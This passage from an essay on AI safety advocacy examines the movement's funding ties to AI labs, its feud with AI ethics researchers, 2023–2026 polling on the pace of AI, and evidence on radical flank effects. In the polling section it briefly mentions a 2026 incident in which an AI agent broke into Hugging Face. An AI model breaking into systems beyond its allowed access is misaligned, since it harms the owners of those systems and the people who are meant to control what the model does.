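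But the statement didn't propose any rule, so the companies lost nothing by signing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, and two years later OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is somewhat stronger evidence that access to companies gets results, because in it he committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic could still withdraw that promise, which it couldn't do if the law required the evaluators.

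Campos and Schiff worry that the ties make the field's main organizations reluctant to fund anything that AI leaders would consider too hostile. They give no examples of donors refusing grants for this reason. Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND is some evidence against their worry, because a researcher there promoted the licences that Clark opposed. A stronger test would be whether donors with Anthropic shares pay for campaigns to pause all development of more advanced models, including Anthropic's.

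Closeness can also lead a safety group to speed up AI by accident. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the field, closed one of its main programmes partly because its staff feared it had helped to accelerate AI progress. People in the field still disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic make the world safer. Some argue that these companies care more about risk than competitors such as Meta, while others argue that they did more than anyone to start the AI race.

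This difference is smaller than it looks. Many nuclear think tanks took money from weapons companies, and arms control benefited from insiders such as William Perry, a former Pentagon official. Perry was useful because he knew the weapons, and AI safety donors don't need to own shares in AI companies to fund people with similar knowledge of AI.

### A quarrel with natural allies

AI safety has had much worse relations with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Campos and Schiff think these researchers are more natural allies for AI safety than AI companies are, since they also want outside audits and more openness. But the two groups accused each other of working on the wrong problem. Some ethicists called extinction risk pseudoscience and a distraction, and some safety researchers thought present harms were tiny compared with human extinction.

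Personal grievances made this worse. After the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some ethicists asked why he had said nothing when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had refused to withdraw a paper on the problems of large language models. Gebru later founded her own institute and wanted to launch a "Slow AI" movement. The ethicists and the people worried about extinction both wanted slower AI, but they could not campaign together. When the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, Gebru and other ethicists sharply criticized its emphasis on extinction.

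Campos and Schiff recommend splitting the disagreement into smaller questions, such as which AI abilities matter, how far ahead to look, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to concentrate on extreme harms. Two researchers may agree on more of these questions than they expect. They can also support the same rule for different reasons. AI safety groups have since joined labour unions and child safety groups, each for different reasons, to protect state AI laws. That alliance has far more members than the safety groups had alone.

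### What the public wants

The public has long been more cautious about AI than the industry. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports on a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. At the time, Campos and Schiff found that the largest AI safety protest movement was very small and consisted mostly of experts. They attribute this partly to the field's early focus on technical research.

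Three years later, most American adults still thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was moving too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The earlier poll asked voters what they wanted to happen, while the later one asked all adults about the current pace. The drop from 72% to 64% therefore doesn't mean that people became less worried, and we can't use the two polls to judge whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind. The polls do suggest that most people were cautious before any AI agent had broken into Hugging Face.

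According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own, and even more worry about people using models to harm others. Very few want to stop AI completely. Most want to slow down, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. No government could easily do both without an agreement with China. Safety groups that want to slow down and AI companies that want to win a race can therefore both truthfully claim public support.

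Many people who want AI kept under human control also have more personal worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he had no way to control what happened. An AI safety group with local chapters could at least give someone like him a meeting to attend.

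It is harder to win people's votes on an issue than their agreement. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area and still voted Republican. Gallup's question from the 1960s was more useful to an advocate because people had to choose between pollution and other national problems. If a poll made people choose between AI and inflation, probably far fewer than 64% would choose AI. Neither party has an obvious advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on it, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

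The AI companies' own employees may have more influence. The 1,300 employees who asked for slower development in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter are still an elite, but a company can replace its customers more easily than its best engineers. OpenAI's employees had already shown some of this power when they got Brockman to withdraw his political gift. Their power would shrink if AI systems took over more of their work.

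Incidents can also lead regulators to enforce existing laws more often. In 2008 the Humane Society published secret footage of workers mistreating dairy cows at a Californian slaughterhouse. The plant closed after the largest meat recall in American history, and Muehlhauser reports that federal enforcement actions against slaughterhouses rose from about five a year to about 100. An AI incident in California or New York could have a similar effect now that both states have safety laws, but Congress had passed no comparable federal law by the November elections.

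A larger membership wouldn't replace the money from the field's rich donors. If AI safety had 246,000 members, as the Sierra Club did in 1985, and each gave $50, they would raise $12.3 million a year. Anthropic gave Public First Action more than that in a single gift. But members can call legislators, and their donations wouldn't all disappear in one bankruptcy, as Sam Bankman-Fried's did.

### Whether radicals help moderates

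Campos and Schiff think AI safety has also missed out on the radical flank effect, the influence that a movement's radicals have on how people treat its moderates. The effect can help, because a company that fears protesters may prefer to negotiate with moderates, and a modest rule can seem more reasonable next to an extreme demand. It can also hurt if people associate the whole cause with its most alarming supporters.

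AI safety has many people who can talk to AI companies but few who can embarrass them. Henry Spira, an animal advocate who began campaigning in the 1970s, acted as both radical and moderate. He threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with hostile advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly with their employees, and he stopped campaigning against them when they made the changes he wanted.

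Research on the effect is mixed. Herbert Haines (1984) found that moderate American civil rights groups received more money from outside supporters as radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. This matters to patrons, who may have been among the supporters looking for safer groups to fund. But white Americans were also growing more sympathetic to civil rights for other reasons, and a historical study can't fully separate the effect of that change from the effect of the radical groups.

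Experiments suggest that extreme protesters may lose support for themselves while making moderates in the same movement look better by comparison. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced people's support for the movement behind them. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) told participants about a moderate and a more radical faction of the same movement, and participants liked the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics. These results may not carry over to legislators, who have to deal with real protesters for years, because the participants were reacting to a short description.

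In the 2022 experiments, moderate groups looked better when other groups used radical tactics, but not when those groups only had radical goals. This is discouraging for AI safety, because its radicals mostly have radical goals. MIRI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, but its president argues for this in books and in meetings with members of Congress. Groups such as PauseAI hold protests, which are unlikely to shock anyone if they stay small and legal. More extreme tactics might make moderate groups look better to some voters, but a charity can't pay for lawbreaking. The White House, which already calls the movement sectarian, would also have little reason to distinguish lawbreakers from the researchers who share their donors.
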